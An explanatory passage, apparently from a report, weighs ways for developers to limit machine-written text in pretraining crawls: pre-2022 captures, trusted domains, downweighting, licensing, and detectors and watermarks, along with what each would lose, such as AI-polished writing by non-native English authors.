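Developers can act without waiting for platforms or lawmakers. The surest method is to use pages that a crawler captured before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when machine-written text was still rare. The capture date is more reliable than the date shown on a page, which the site owner can set to anything. Old crawls are free to download, so the main drawback is that the developer leaves out later text.

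Dropping the later crawls from Olmo 3's data, where about 7% of pages are machine-written, would discard about 13 human pages for every machine-written one. For the August 2026 crawl, which is 24% machine-written, the ratio is about three to one. Many of the discarded human pages also appear in older crawls, but pages about events after 2022 do not. As the older crawls age, a model trained on them will miss more of what has happened since, even after fine-tuning.

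Developers could compromise by taking older material from the whole web and newer material only from trusted sources, such as .gov and .edu sites, where machine-written text is much rarer than on .com sites. But universities and governments publish little about consumer products such as dishwashers. Developers could also keep new pages from long-established sites whose writing hasn't clearly changed since 2022, though this would exclude even good sites founded since then.

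Giving less weight to little-linked domains would reduce contamination only slightly. The least-linked 99% of domains hold 70.5% of the pages. If 27.5% of those pages are machine-written, the figure Visokay and colleagues give for the lowest-ranked 90% of domains, then halving the weight of all pages from these domains would reduce the machine-written share of the crawl only from 24% to about 22%. Removing them entirely would reduce it to about 16%, but would discard most of the web, including useful human-written pages such as a retired plumber's careful repair guides.

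Developers can also pay for human writing. At the $10 per freelance article assumed in the earlier example, enough new articles to make up 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens would cost about $420 million. Licensing existing work should be cheaper, but the most valuable authors may be the hardest to persuade. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform that returns part of its AI income to authors who let its AI learn from their work. An author gains by sharing only if the returned fraction is larger than the author's share of the total quality on offer, which includes both human work and what the AI can already produce from others' work. If the platform returned 2%, an author with 1% of the total would agree, but an author with 20% would refuse because sharing would strengthen a competitor.

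Licensing can also attract more machine-written text. Chaimanowong notes that the Shutterstock Contributor Fund pays contributors in proportion to the volume they supply, and warns that without a reliable detector such a fund may encourage people to submit AI-generated work in bulk. Contributors would then have the same incentive as paid posters, in a collection meant to avoid it. Buying work from before 2022 avoids this problem, though again such work contains nothing recent.

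### What blanket removal would discard

Removing every page that contains any machine-written text would drastically shrink the supply of new text. *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* (Uko, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of around 900,000 new webpages by Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. Roughly three-quarters of the pages contained some machine-written text. This share is far higher than the estimates of 35% to 50% for new sites and articles because it includes pages on which a model wrote only a small part.

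Much of this text may be worth keeping. A Vietnamese engineer who writes about pump repair in imperfect English may ask a model to correct the grammar. The facts come from the engineer's own work and may appear nowhere else in English. A ban on AI-assisted text would hurt such authors more than native speakers, who need less help, and the corpus would contain less knowledge from places where few people write fluent English. A watermark doesn't solve this problem because, as Southern notes, it can also appear on human writing that Claude has edited.

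Removing only text that a model wrote in full would cause less damage, and detectors such as EditLens can help distinguish it from human writing that a model has polished. But the engineer might instead give the model a page of notes in Vietnamese and ask for an English article. A detector would classify both that article and a dishwasher guide that a model wrote from memory as fully machine-written, and its output wouldn't show which of the two contains something new.
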